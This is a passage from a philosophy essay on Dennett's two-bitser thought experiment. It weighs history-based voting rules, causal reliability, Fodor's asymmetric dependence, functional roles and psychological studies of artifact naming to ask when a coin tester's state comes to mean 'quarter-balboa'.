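| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history | 10 years | 90 years |
| Last year only | 6 months | about 11 months |
| Half-life of one month | about 1 month | a little over 3 months |
| Half-life of one year | about 1 year | about 3.3 years |
| Half-life of five years | about 4 years | about 15 years |

The dates also depend on whether we count coins or days of service. If we count coins, and the site in Panama is twice as busy as the one in Ohio, QB gets its simple majority after five years using the whole history, four months using only the last year, and seven months using a half-life of one year. If we count days, the dates in the table stay the same.

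The chosen, misrouted and unnoticed machines all change on the same date if they take the same coins, because under these rules nobody's decisions matter. If the half-life is one year, the chosen machine makes more than 143,000 mistakes while doing what the franchise-holder bought it to do. A gradual change is more plausible for the unnoticed machine, since nothing else in its history marks a turning point.

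The mixed-coin machine shows that a vote among past coins is not enough to settle what a state means. Suppose half the coins it takes in Panama are U.S. quarters. If its whole history counts, quarter-balboas never become the majority, so its state keeps meaning Q even though the owner welcomes both coins. If only the last year counts, the vote is almost tied after the first year in Panama, and a busload of tourists carrying U.S. quarters could tip it. A short half-life makes such reversals more likely. The latest week's coins carry about 15 percent of the total weight if the half-life is one month, but only a little over 1 percent if it is one year.

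Adding "a coin worth twenty-five cents here now" as another candidate reading would not solve the problem. This reading fits every welcome coin the machine has ever accepted, including all those in Ohio, so it would have won by a wide margin before the machine left the United States. A voting rule works only if something else has already ruled out the broader readings.

### Fodor's whistle

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's appeal to learning requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it has one. He questioned whether anything marks the end of the first period.

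Dretske needs the line because misrepresentation is possible only after learning ends. Suppose the trainable tester accepts a K-slug on Monday, while it is still learning, and another on Wednesday, after learning has finished. Accepting Monday's slug is part of the history that gives the state its meaning, but accepting Wednesday's is a mistake. If the tester's adjustments shrank gradually, it is hard to see what could have happened on Tuesday to make only the second acceptance a mistake.

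A mechanic could set a clear cutoff by locking the settings on Tuesday, but this would establish only the time at which the mechanism stopped changing. The ordinary two-bitser's settings never change, and Dennett still thinks its state can come to mean QB.

Dennett agrees with Fodor's objection and extends it. If learning can give a state its meaning within an animal's lifetime, he argues, natural selection can do the same for innate states over the lifetime of a species, so we must also ask when the meaning of those states becomes fixed. Just as a wrist bone became the panda's thumb, an innate representation that means one thing to an animal can come to mean something else to its descendants in a new environment. Fodor asked when a meaning first becomes settled, and Dennett doubts that it ever settles permanently.

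A defender of design intent does have a whistle, since the machine's meaning is complete when it leaves the factory.

### One more coin

Any rule based on the amount of use also faces a more general argument:

1. After one quarter-balboa, the machine's history of use has not yet changed what its state means.
2. If some number of quarter-balboas isn't enough to change the meaning, one more won't be enough either.
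3. So no number of quarter-balboas is ever enough.

The argument also works in reverse. If thirty years in Panama are enough, then thirty years with one fewer coin must be enough too, and so on down to the first coin. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version was about removing grains from a heap of sand.

Under the voting rules, the second step fails at one particular coin. If the majority of the whole history decides, that coin is the 1,435,793rd quarter-balboa. The coin before it produces a tie and this one breaks it, but the customer, the owner and the tester can be exactly the same for both coins. It would be strange if that one coin turned a machine that is wrong about quarter-balboas into one that is right about them.

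But a sorites argument can't show that use never changes meaning, because similar arguments would show that nobody is ever bald and that children never grow up. The words "bald" and "grown up" mark useful distinctions, although nobody can point to the hair or the day that makes the difference. The two-bitser could likewise have a clear record of American service at first and a clear record of Panamanian service thirty years later, with a doubtful period in between. If a firm needed a date for the change, perhaps to report how many mistakes its machines made each year, it could choose a reasonable one, much as the law sets a voting age, without having discovered when the meaning changed.

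Michaelson offers a way to date the start of a new practice without counting. Later events can make it true that an earlier one was the start of something. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies", for example, count as the first scat singing only because other singers took it up. In the same way, Dias's first use of "Madagascar" for the island could begin the new practice because people went on using the name that way. Michaelson prefers to say that Dias was also still taking part in the old practice, so what he referred to depends on which practice we have in mind.

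By analogy, accepting the first quarter-balboa would count as the beginning of the machine's new role if the machine went on to serve in Panama for years. If someone had shipped it home the next morning, accepting the coin would have been a mistake. This gives the new role a starting date without a threshold, but nobody could know that day which case it was. The account is also still vague, because it doesn't specify how long the machine must stay for its first coin to count as a beginning. A week is probably too short, and ten years is surely enough.

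Michaelson admits he can't say exactly when the old practice of calling the mainland "Madagascar" died out. He doesn't think this counts against his theory, since anyone who believes linguistic practices can die faces the same question. That seems right, and anyone who thinks a coin tester's meaning can fade can use the same defence.

Accepting borderline cases doesn't remove the disagreement between the rules or help us choose between them, however. Suppose we treat the meaning as doubtful whenever quarter-balboas have between 40 and 60 percent of the vote. The doubtful period lasts about seven months with a half-life of one year, but more than eight years if we count the whole history. After five years in Panama, quarter-balboas have about 97 percent of the vote under the half-life rule and 33 percent under the whole-history rule. Both figures are outside the doubtful range, so the coin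 that drops that day is clearly correct under the first rule and clearly a mistake under the second.

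## Causal reliability as the criterion

Voting rules depend on coins that the machine took years ago. A simpler proposal depends only on how the machine works now. Its accepting state means whatever reliably causes it, or whatever the machine is good at detecting. It doesn't matter what the makers intended, who owns the machine or where it has been. An engineer could work out what the state means in an afternoon by testing the machine with assorted coins.

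The idea starts from cases in which one thing is a sign of another without anyone having to intend the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* mentions smoke, which means fire, and the rings in a tree stump, which show how old the tree was when it died. Jerry Fodor called the simplest way of extending this to thoughts the "crude causal theory". According to *Covariance II*, the theory holds that a type of symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause the symbol to occur. This implies that the two-bitser's accepting state means "quarter" if quarters reliably cause it.

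### Dretske's doorbell

Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of meaning, only one of which can be false. A child's spots have natural meaning, so they can mean measles only if she has measles. The sentence "she has measles" has the other kind, because someone can say it when she doesn't.

Dretske's example is a doorbell. When the wiring is sound, the ring naturally means that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit rings the bell, the ring doesn't naturally mean this. But a person who goes to the door and finds nobody there will still think the bell gave a false signal. To explain this, Dretske introduced functional meaning, which is what a sign is supposed to mean naturally, given its function. A doorbell's function is to indicate that someone is pressing the button, so the ring functionally means this even when a short circuit causes it.

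As Feser (2010) explains, the doorbell gets this function from the people who use it. Dretske looked to learning for natural functions in animals that didn't depend on anyone's purposes. For a coin tester, however, functional meaning still depends on whose purposes matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a column of mercury in a glass tube. Its height depends on temperature and air pressure, so people can use it as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. The physical connections are the same in both cases, and the use determines which quantity the column measures.

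To be an independent criterion, reliability therefore has to rely on natural meaning. Whether the accepting state naturally means "quarter" depends on what else people put into the slot. It could have that meaning in a town where people insert only quarters. Once K-slugs are in circulation, the state can occur without a quarter, so it naturally means only that a disc with certain physical properties is in the slot, and accepting a slug is not a mistake.

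### Quarter, quarter-balboa or slug

Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem, because the meaning turns into a list joined by "or". For the two-bitser, the steps are as follows:

1. Suppose the accepting state means whatever reliably causes it.
2. U.S. quarters, quarter-balboas and K-slugs all reliably cause it.
3. So the state means "U.S. quarter or quarter-balboa or K-slug here now".
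4. Each of these objects makes that content correct, so accepting any of them is correct.

If somebody invents another good slug, it joins the list. A defender of reliability can still count some acceptances as mistakes, such as one that a rare power surge causes without any coin. But this leaves out the kind of mistake the example was supposed to explain, which is accepting a good slug, and the owner complains about good slugs because they work so reliably.

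Dennett makes the same point about a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. The signal from the frog's eye is wrong if it means "fly", but right if it means only "small dark moving patch", in which case any mistake must occur later, in what the brain does with the signal. We can always remove the error from the signal by giving it a less demanding meaning. For the two-bitser, that meaning is "disc of this size and weight here now".

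The reliability criterion may not even select the disc as what the state means. A coin produces a signal in the tester's sensor, and the signal produces the accepting state. Since the tester rejects a few good quarters, the signal is a more reliable cause of the state than any coin is. On this criterion, the state would therefore mean something like "the sensor is giving its usual signal", and would not be about money at all.

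The proposal also has trouble with states that are always wrong. Suppose draughts set off the ghost detector's lamp. If reliability fixed meaning, the lit lamp would mean "draught here now" and would be right every time, even though its inventor and buyers thought it was about ghosts. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici raises a related objection. Imagine a mental state that means "intrinsically heavy", and suppose that no object is heavy independently of gravity. Many objects on Earth could still trigger the state reliably. Someone in that state might reasonably infer that one of these objects would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. We can explain this mistake by saying that the state misrepresents the object, but not if the state means only what reliably causes it.

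### Normal conditions

An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. The philosopher Dennis Stampe suggested something like this in the 1970s. A tree adds one ring a year if the weather is normal, so twelve rings can mean twelve years even though a terrible season might have left no ring. Normal conditions for a two-bitser might be that customers use real money, which would exclude slugs.

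Fodor replied that a state could have one meaning in one set of conditions and another in a different set, with nothing to make the first set the normal one. His point applies to the machine moved to Panama, whose state means Q if Ohio's conditions are normal and QB if Panama's are. Calling Ohio normal because the factory built the machine for use there, or Panama normal because the owner wants it there now, abandons reliability for somebody's purpose.

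### Counting frequencies

Perhaps the state means whatever most often causes it. Entering that state in response to a slug would then be a mistake wherever slugs are rare, regardless of what anyone wants. The voting rules for the machine's track record counted only welcome coins, but a pure frequency rule has to count slugs too, because excluding them would mean assuming that they are unwelcome.

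The numbers below are invented. Suppose the tester accepts 98 percent of U.S. quarters, quarter-balboas and K-slugs alike, since it can't distinguish them. Let q, b and k be the numbers of each that people insert, and let r be the rate of acceptance. The probability that an accepted object is a quarter-balboa is

rb / (rq + rb + rk) = b / (q + b + k).

The machine accepts all three kinds of object at about the same rate, so that rate doesn't affect the probability that an accepted object is a quarter-balboa. In Ohio, 10,000 insertions might include 9,940 U.S. quarters, 10 quarter-balboas and 50 K-slugs. The machine accepts about 9,800 of these objects, of which about 10 are quarter-balboas, so the probability is about 0.1 percent. In Dennett's Panama, the numbers of quarters and quarter-balboas could be swapped. The last row shows the case where somebody in Panama has begun to sell K-slugs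 cheaply.

| Place | U.S. quarter | Quarter-balboa | K-slug | Most frequent cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | U.S. quarter |
| Dennett's Panama | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.5% | quarter-balboa |
| Dennett's Panama, flooded with slugs | 0.1% | 29.9% | 70.0% | K-slug |

On this rule, the meaning changes at the border. The first quarter-balboa is a correct QB even if the machine arrived by mistake and nobody has noticed it, because quarter-balboas are what people in its new surroundings put into machines. This answers Dennett's question clearly, but we have to decide how large the surroundings are. A machine in an airport arrivals hall might receive mostly U.S. quarters from passengers who have just landed. Its state means Q if the surroundings are the hall, but QB if they are the country. Moving the machine outside to the taxi rank might then change what its state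 means.

The flood of slugs is a more serious problem for the frequency rule. Once K-slugs are the most frequent cause of the accepting state, the rule implies that the state means "K-slug here now", so the machine is correct when it accepts a slug and mistaken when it accepts a genuine quarter-balboa. An owner who found a cash box full of slugs would say that the machine had been making mistakes all week, and she might pay for a better sensor. Under the frequency rule, however, the old sensor was already detecting slugs fairly accurately.

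Requiring a higher probability than a bare majority doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because a broader reading is always at least as probable as a narrower one that it includes. In Ohio, "U.S. quarter" has a probability of 99.4 percent, "U.S. quarter or quarter-balboa" has 99.5 percent, and the list of all three has 100 percent, so only the full list would pass if we required certainty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Rupert's "Best Test Theory" holds that a symbol refers to the kind of thing that triggers it in the largest share of encounters, not the kind that has triggered it the most times. If one kind triggers a symbol in four out of six encounters and another in three out of three, the symbol refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more times. Rupert offers the theory only for mental terms that refer to natural kinds, such as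 dogs, so he doesn't claim that it covers coins.

If we borrowed his method anyway, a large number of slugs wouldn't by itself change what the state means, but a single coin could. Suppose the machine has accepted 98 percent of quarters over ten years in Ohio. If it then accepts the first quarter-balboa it receives in Panama, the success rate for quarter-balboas is 100 percent, so the state now means QB. In the same way, the first K-slug the machine accepted in Ohio would have made it a slug detector. In the long run, the rates for quarters, quarter-balboas and K-slugs would be practically equal, and small differences such as wear on the coins would determine the meaning.

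### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to explain error without appealing to frequencies, histories or purposes. Suppose someone sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says "horse". Fodor argued that cows can cause people to say "horse" only because horses do. If horses no longer caused people to say "horse", cows wouldn't either, but horses would still cause people to say it even if nobody ever mistook a cow for one. Fodor called this one-way dependence asymmetric.

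Put in terms of the accepting state, the theory implies that the state means "U.S. quarter" if:

- it is a law that U.S. quarters cause the state;
- anything else that causes it does so only because U.S. quarters do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition excludes cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A dog learns to salivate at a bell because it already salivated at food, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

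We apply the theory by imagining that one connection is broken and asking whether the others survive. One way to break the connection between quarters and the accepting state is to alter the tester so that it no longer responds to a quarter's weight and size. It would then reject quarter-balboas and K-slugs as well. Altering it to stop responding to quarter-balboas would also make it reject quarters, so the connections for quarters and quarter-balboas depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade". If either had failed to trigger the thought "jade", the other would have failed too.

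The other way is to change one of the coins. If the U.S. Mint made quarters heavier, the tester would reject them but still accept quarter-balboas. If Panama made its coin heavier, the tester would still accept U.S. quarters. Neither connection now depends on the other, so there is still no asymmetry between the coins.

However, the tester accepts quarters only because it accepts discs of a certain size and weight, and it would still accept such discs if quarters became heavier. Given this asymmetry, the state seems to mean "disc of this size and weight here now" by Fodor's test, which makes accepting a slug correct.

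The fact that K-slugs have their shape because quarters work in the machine is a weak basis for restoring the asymmetry. If the mint changed its coins and the factory changed its testers to match, the makers of slugs would have to follow. But this dependence reflects which connection came first, and it holds only because people want quarters and drinks. Critics of Fodor's theory of mind similarly ask why foxes can trigger someone's "dog" state only because dogs can, if not because the state already means "dog". Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that neither Fodor's theory nor Dretske's does what its author hoped.

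Fodor could reply that his theory is about thoughts and was never meant to cover vending machines. Dennett therefore objects to it as a theory of thoughts. He asks how Fodor knows that his mental word "horse" means *horse* and not *horse or other four-legged animal that looks like a horse*, since the lookalikes would trigger the word just as horses do. According to Dennett, Fodor must either claim to know this by introspection or appeal to what the mental mechanism is supposed to do. Introspection is no help with a coin tester, and the second option brings back the kind of purpose that Fodor wanted to avoid.

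### Functions as present causal roles

We can use the machine's present workings without treating every reliable cause alike. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a component's function is the causal role it plays in a larger system, regardless of why the component is there. To find this function, we choose a capacity of the whole system and ask what the component contributes to it.

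Beth Preston's system functions are roles of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stack of plates that a cook uses to press moisture out of tofu. Pressing tofu is the plates' system function while they are doing it, but their proper function is still to hold food.

In a Panamanian firm that sells drinks, the tester helps the firm earn money by releasing drinks in exchange for coins that the firm can spend. In Dennett's Panama these coins are quarter-balboas, so the tester has this role from the first day, whether or not anybody chose it or knows about it. The account can also explain what is wrong with slugs. A K-slug produces the same accepting state but contributes nothing to the firm's income. A flood of slugs would therefore stop the tester from helping the firm earn money, but it would not turn the machine into a slug detector.

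This result depends on choosing the firm's income as the capacity that matters. If we choose the capacity to dispense drinks, slugs work as well as money. If we consider the group of friends who know about K-slugs and get free drinks, the tester's role is to accept K-slugs. All of these descriptions are true, and Cummins's account doesn't make any one of them the standard for correctness. We prefer the firm's income because we assume the machine is there to earn it.

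Malfunction is difficult for the same reason. A jammed tester plays no part in the firm's sales, so if its present role alone determines its function, it has no function to fail at. We could say it would have the role if it were working, but then we need to know what counts as working. Preston can at least say that a jammed two-bitser is failing at its proper function, but that function concerns U.S. quarters even when the machine is in Panama.

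### Reading function from performance

Dennett (1990) also looks to present capacities when he advises judging an object by what it evidently does well, but he adds the question of which capacity would make good sense of the object's design. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* gives the example of the Antikythera mechanism, an elaborate set of bronze gears that divers found in an ancient Greek shipwreck in 1900. People wondered whether it had been a clock or the works of a moving statue. Calculations showed that its wheels would have turned at the right rates to represent what the Greeks knew about the planets, so it was almost certainly a model of the heavens.

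Poor performance can count against an interpretation too. The French architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought that a device called a *cerce*, used in building cathedral vaults, was a movable support. John Fitchen argued that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it as a support would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was an adjustable template. Dennett similarly says that if an object would have been a demonstrably bad cherry-pitter, that counts against calling it one.

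Dennett applies the same criterion to old objects put to new uses. Compared with their modern competitors, flatirons are now much better at holding up books than at ironing, so he is happy to call one a bookend.

This advice improves on the bare frequency rule. Interpreted as a quarter-balboa detector, the machine in Ohio is right about one time in a thousand, so the interpretation is very poor there. In Dennett's Panama, the machine is right 99.4 percent of the time under the same interpretation. When slugs flood the market, "K-slug detector" fits most of the acceptances, but a slug detector that rewarded each slug with a drink would be foolishly designed. So a sensible interpreter can keep reading the state as QB if she considers both how often the machine is right and what it is useful for.

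Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen object that what a thing is best at is often not what it is for. They argue, with evidence from psychology and archaeology, that people who interpret artifacts do rely on makers' intentions, and that interpretations would be less simple and less precise without them. For example, someone who judged Dennett's flatiron only by what it does best today would call it a bookend, but someone who asked why it has a handle and a smooth, flat base would conclude that its maker meant it for pressing clothes. Knowing the makers' intentions would also make an interpretation of the two-bitser more precise. It works equally well with either coin, but we could learn from a factory note which one the makers had in mind.

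Even the Antikythera mechanism can support their side. Its fit with the planets would be an amazing coincidence if nobody had intended it, so its performance may matter mainly as evidence of its maker's purpose. By the same reasoning, an archaeologist who dug up the two-bitser in Panama and knew nothing about American coins would probably conclude that somebody had designed it for quarter-balboas. She would be wrong, although it was used for them. Dennett can accept this, since he wants interpretations that remain useful, not just correct guesses about the past. But an interpretation can be useful without being the only correct account of what the accepting state means.

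### One verdict for three machines

How the machine reached Panama and whether anybody chose it make no difference under any of these criteria. If the chosen, misrouted and unnoticed machines work in the same surroundings, their states therefore mean the same thing by these criteria from the first day.

| Criterion | Chosen, misrouted and unnoticed machines | Mixed-coin machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
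| Any reliable cause | "U.S. quarter or quarter-balboa or K-slug here now" | the same |
| Most frequent cause | QB | Q or QB, depending on which coin is more common |
| Asymmetric dependence | "disc of this size and weight here now" | the same |
| Role in earning money | QB | "a coin worth twenty-five cents here now" |

The last row is the most plausible, especially for the unnoticed machine, which has been earning money from quarter-balboas all along. It matches Dennett's view that the chosen machine's first acceptance in Panama is correct, though not his reason, which is that the franchise-holder selected the machine. But it conflicts with his view that the misrouted machine's first acceptance means nothing.

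Even in the last row, QB isn't the only reading that fits the machine's role. The tester earns money by accepting coins its owner can spend, as it did in Ohio. If its state means "spendable coin here now", then accepting U.S. quarters is correct in Ohio, accepting quarter-balboas is correct in Dennett's Panama, and accepting K-slugs is a mistake in both. Moving the machine would then have changed which coins satisfy the state's meaning, but not the meaning itself.

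## Errors of habit on the first coin

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, asks whether the machine, after ten years of accepting U.S. quarters, might mistake its first quarter-balboa in Panama for one, in a "force-of-habit error". The accepting state can be wrong about that coin only if it means something more specific than "spendable coin here now".

This is an error only if the state still means Q when the coin drops and Q does not cover the new coin. If the state already means QB, or means nothing, the machine has not mistaken anything for a quarter. We have to know that the state means Q before we can say that the machine has made an error of habit, so we cannot use the error to decide between Q and QB.

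The word "habit" also implies that the machine's past helped to cause the mistake, and in the two-bitser it didn't. Suppose the factory ships a brand-new two-bitser to Panama alongside the old one, which has been in service for ten years. Both machines accept their first quarter-balboa because it has the right size, weight and metal.

If the designer's purpose fixes what the accepting state means, both machines make the same mistake, and the new one has had no time to form a habit. Years of use could still matter to that meaning, and only someone who thinks they do has a reason to call the mistake one of habit.

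### Faults, outdated labels and slips

An error of habit is not a malfunction. *Teleological Functionalism*, a dissertation in the philosophy of mind, considers a view that explains misrepresentation by analogy with malfunction. On that view, a state represents what should have caused it, even if something else did, so accepting a quarter-balboa is an error if a U.S. quarter should have caused the state. But the tester can make this error while in perfect order. If a worn spring lets a washer through, a mechanic can fix the problem by fitting a new tester of the same model, but the new tester would still accept quarter-balboas.

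An error of habit also differs from an observer's outdated description. Suppose a clerk at the American company still lists the machine as a quarter detector long after the franchise-holder has bought it and put it to work in Panama. He hears that it has accepted a coin and writes down "U.S. quarter". If the state now means QB, the only mistake is in his records. Readers of Dennett's story can easily make the same mistake, because Dennett first uses the letter Q for the machine's physical state in the United States. A reader who keeps using that letter in Panama may take the old name as a sign that the state has kept its old meaning.

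A person's slip of habit conflicts with something she knows. In January, for example, she may write last year's date on a cheque although she knows what year it is, and she would correct it at once if she noticed. The two-bitser, however, has no better information that conflicts with its acceptance of the coin, and further tests with the same sensor would not reveal the difference between the coins.

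PhilPapers' *Externalism and slow switching* describes a closer human parallel, a thought experiment in which a man called Oscar goes from Earth to Twin Earth without realising it. Intuitively, just after the move, Oscar's word "water" still denotes H2O, so he is mistaken when he points to a glass of the local liquid, XYZ, and calls it water. Philosophers who think surroundings help fix content often add that his word comes to denote XYZ over time.

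An error of habit seems quite plausible here, but Oscar's case differs from the two-bitser's. Oscar remembers drinking water at home and would say that the glass contains the same stuff, while the two-bitser has no way to compare a new coin with the coins it took in Ohio.

### The counter that nobody reset

Dennett's counter gives the machine something slightly more like a memory. It goes from 1,435,792 to 1,435,793 on the first Panamanian coin. This arguably favours Q, because the earlier coins were U.S. quarters and the counter adds the new coin to the same total, so it counts a quarter-balboa as one more quarter.

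But this assumes that the counter was counting U.S. quarters. Nothing on the dial specifies what the number is a total of, and after the first quarter-balboa the different possibilities give different results. Ignoring any slugs the machine has accepted, they are:

| What the counter is supposed to count | Correct total | Reading of 1,435,793 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. quarters | 1,435,792 | 1 too many |
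| Quarter-balboas | 1 | 1,435,792 too many |
| Coins worth twenty-five cents | 1,435,793 | accurate |

To decide what the counter is supposed to count, we would have to ask what people use it for; looking at the number isn't enough. If the franchise-holder wants to know how much money should be in the cash box, she will note the figure on the day the machine arrives and subtract it from later readings. For her, everything after 1,435,792 is a count of quarter-balboas, and resetting the dial would only save her the subtraction.

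It would also be odd if resetting the counter changed what the accepting state meant. American mechanics might have set it back to zero at every annual service, and nobody would think the state lost its meaning each time. If two owners swapped the counters on their machines, each machine's accepting state would still mean what it did before.

A high number on the counter is still useful evidence that a machine is second-hand. When a family buys a former taxi, the odometer still includes the miles it drove as a taxi, but those miles don't make it a taxi now. Dennett doesn't give the counter any weight in his own answer either.

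### The detector made to order for Panama

The Panamanian government's made-to-order q-balber is physically identical to the two-bitser, but its makers and owners want it to accept quarter-balboas. To make the two machines match completely, suppose the government's contractor fitted a second-hand counter that already read 1,435,792. Nobody would say that this gave the new machine a habit of detecting U.S. quarters. So if the old two-bitser makes an error and the new machine doesn't, no trace inside either machine explains the difference.

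If a thing's present internal condition fixes what its states mean, then when one of two identical machines is right about a coin, the other must be right too. Many philosophers reject this principle for minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, the main arguments against it are thought experiments, such as Twin Earth, that purport to show that internally identical subjects can have different thoughts because their environments differ.

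Those thought experiments don't quite cover the two machines in Panama, because these machines share an environment and differ only in their histories and the purposes behind them. They could stand side by side and take coins from the same customers. If present surroundings settled whatever the mechanism leaves open about meaning, the old machine's state would mean the same as the new one's as soon as the old machine arrived, and there would be no error of habit.

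The error is possible only if a state's meaning can depend on what happened to the machine earlier, or on what somebody once wanted from it. The duplicate is not a problem for anyone who accepts this, because two things can differ only in where they came from, as a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery can.

### A camera that expects quarters

A different kind of detector could make an error of habit in a more literal sense, because its past could cause the wrong result. The figures in the following example are invented, except for Dennett's count. Suppose a detector has a camera and two internal states, labelled "quarter" and "balboa". Saying that it judges a coin to be a quarter means only that it enters the "quarter" state. Its program combines the camera's evidence with a record of how many coins of each kind it has received.

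When the detector reaches Panama, the record contains 1,435,792 quarters and no balboas. Treating balboas as impossible would be rash, so the program uses a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and adds one imaginary coin of each kind before calculating the odds. This gives odds of 1,435,793 to 1 in favour of a quarter before the camera takes a picture there.

Then the first quarter-balboa drops. Suppose the resulting picture is 1,000 times as likely to come from a balboa as from a quarter. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for combining earlier odds with new evidence, the odds in favour of a quarter fall by a factor of 1,000:

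1,435,793 / 1,000 ≈ 1,436 to 1

The detector still classifies the coin as a quarter. This would have been sensible in Ohio, where almost every such picture would have come from a worn or dirty quarter. In Panama it is a mistake, caused partly by the detector's ten years of quarters. A detector with the same camera but only two days of service, at 393 coins a day, would have started with odds of 787 to 1 and classified the coin correctly.

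Now suppose that someone checks each coin after the detector has judged it and enters its true kind in the record. After n confirmed balboas, the odds from the record are 1,435,793 to n + 1. If the camera's evidence is equally strong every time, the detector judges the next balboa correctly once

1,000 × (n + 1) > 1,435,793.

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is n = 1,435. The detector therefore misclassifies 1,435 balboas before it classifies one correctly, which takes a little under four days at 393 a day.

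Without the confirmations, the detector might never stop mistaking balboas for quarters. If the program added the detector's own classifications to the record, it would count each balboa as another quarter, making the next mistake more likely. But if the program kept a separate record for each country, the detector would start in Panama with even odds, and the camera's evidence would be enough for it to identify the first coin correctly.

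The calculation dates the change in the detector's judgments, but not any change in what they mean. We counted the first 1,435 judgments as mistakes because we assumed that the "quarter" state means a quarter. The arithmetic would be the same if we called the two states A and B. Suppose a new owner in Panama uses state A to release a drink and state B to reject the coin as foreign. For her, A could mean "local coin here now". The first 1,435 judgments would then be correct, and the next would be the first mistake. The person who checks the coins already assumes that A means "quarter", because she enters balboas under B.

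A detector can stop making mistakes in two ways. It can change which judgment it makes while the content of each judgment stays the same, as when the camera detector starts to judge "balboa". Or the content can change while the detector responds to the coin as before. The two-bitser has only one accepting state and can't learn, so with its original sensor, only a change of content could end its errors about quarter-balboas. Its behaviour would be the same before and after, so a rule for dating changes in meaning has to depend on more than the machine's responses.

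### The first stegosaurus with cooling fins

Biologists face a similar question about the first appearance of a useful trait. Dennett cites an example from Elliott Sober, who imagined the very first fins to appear on the back of a stegosaurus. The animal had them because of a mutation, not because of selection. Suppose they cooled it down, and its descendants kept the fins for that reason. Were the first fins already an adaptation for cooling? Sober gives three options, each of which suggests a verdict on the first quarter-balboa:

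| Sober's option | Verdict on the first quarter-balboa |
| --- | --- |
| Only populations that persist through time have adaptations, not single animals | Taken on its own, the acceptance is neither correct nor mistaken |
| The first fins were an adaptation because of what happened later | The acceptance is a correct QB because of the machine's later service |
| The first fins were not an adaptation, but later ones were | The acceptance is not a QB, but later ones are |

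If only populations can have adaptations, and nobody ever copies the machine, its thousandth acceptance in Panama might have no more meaning than its first, unless we treat its long run of acceptances as the population. Using later events to determine what an acceptance means avoids this problem, but it makes the meaning of the first acceptance depend on whether the machine stays in service.

Sober is inclined to say that the first fins were not an adaptation but later ones were. This is close to Dennett's view that the misrouted machine's first acceptance of the new coin means nothing. But the two-bitser had a job before it moved. If its state doesn't yet mean QB, it may still mean Q, and then accepting the coin is an error of habit. None of Sober's options corresponds to that error, because the first fins had no earlier function and so, if they weren't for cooling, weren't for anything.

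The comparison also fits the chosen machine poorly, because its owner, unlike natural selection, could select it for something it had not yet done.

Real stegosaurs may have been more like the two-bitser than Sober's imaginary one is. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 2010 Farlow and coauthors found no indication that a stegosaurus's back plates had evolved to regulate its temperature. The plates now appear to have evolved for display. Scientific American's *Stegosaurs and the Species Recognition Hypothesis* similarly says that they may have helped with temperature but probably did not evolve for that reason.

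If so, the plates already had one function when they first helped to cool an animal, just as the two-bitser had one when it first accepted a quarter-balboa. But plates that cool an animal can still serve as a display, so biologists could credit them with both functions. The two-bitser's accepting state can't be both Q and QB as easily, because accepting a quarter-balboa is correct if the state is QB but a mistake if it is Q.

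## How people judge artifacts put to a new use

Dennett asks how our intuitions change with the details of the Panama story. Psychologists have put similar stories to groups of people since the late 1980s. In a typical story, one person makes an object for one purpose and someone else uses it for another. Participants then say which purpose or name they think is right.

Some experimenters ask people what an object is, and others ask what it is for. The answers can differ, just as the machine in Panama might still be a two-bitser even if its accepting state had come to mean QB. The experimenters' stories are about objects like nets, teapots and drinking straws, which have no internal state that could be correct or mistaken.

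### The maker's intention

Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, told adults and children about an object that someone had made for one purpose, such as making tea, but that was now used for another, such as watering flowers. They asked whether it was a teapot or a watering can. According to Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008), in *Artifacts and Original Intent*, adults named the object by its original purpose about 80 percent of the time, though only 16 adults took part. Six-year-olds also favored the original purpose, while younger children had no preference.

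Barrett and colleagues wanted to know whether people have this preference only if they grow up among mass-produced goods. They interviewed 24 adults, aged 17 to 63, in Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon, where people still make many things by hand, and gave the same stories to 108 students at the University of Sheffield, aged about 18 to 23. In one story, a man makes an object out of string to catch fish. The river carries it away, and another man finds it, hangs it between two trees and always uses it for resting. Participants had to choose whether it was a fishing net or a hammock. Across four such stories, the Shuar chose the original category 73.6 percent of the time and the students 62.0 percent. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

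The string object resembles the misrouted machine, so the results suggest that most people would still call that machine a two-bitser after its usefulness in Panama was discovered. But the students' preference was modest and depended on the order in which the question named the objects. For each pair, the question always named the same object first, for example the net before the hammock. Students chose the original category 69.3 percent of the time when it was named first, but only 51.0 percent of the time when it was named second.

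The students also seem to have differed consistently in how often they sided with the maker. If each student had been 62 percent likely to side with the maker on each of the four stories, independently of the others, their individual percentages would have had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 24 points. The actual figure was 34, which fits Barrett and colleagues' suggestion that some people think about artifacts in terms of makers and others in terms of current use. Among the Shuar, however, the standard deviation was 23 points, about what chance alone would produce.

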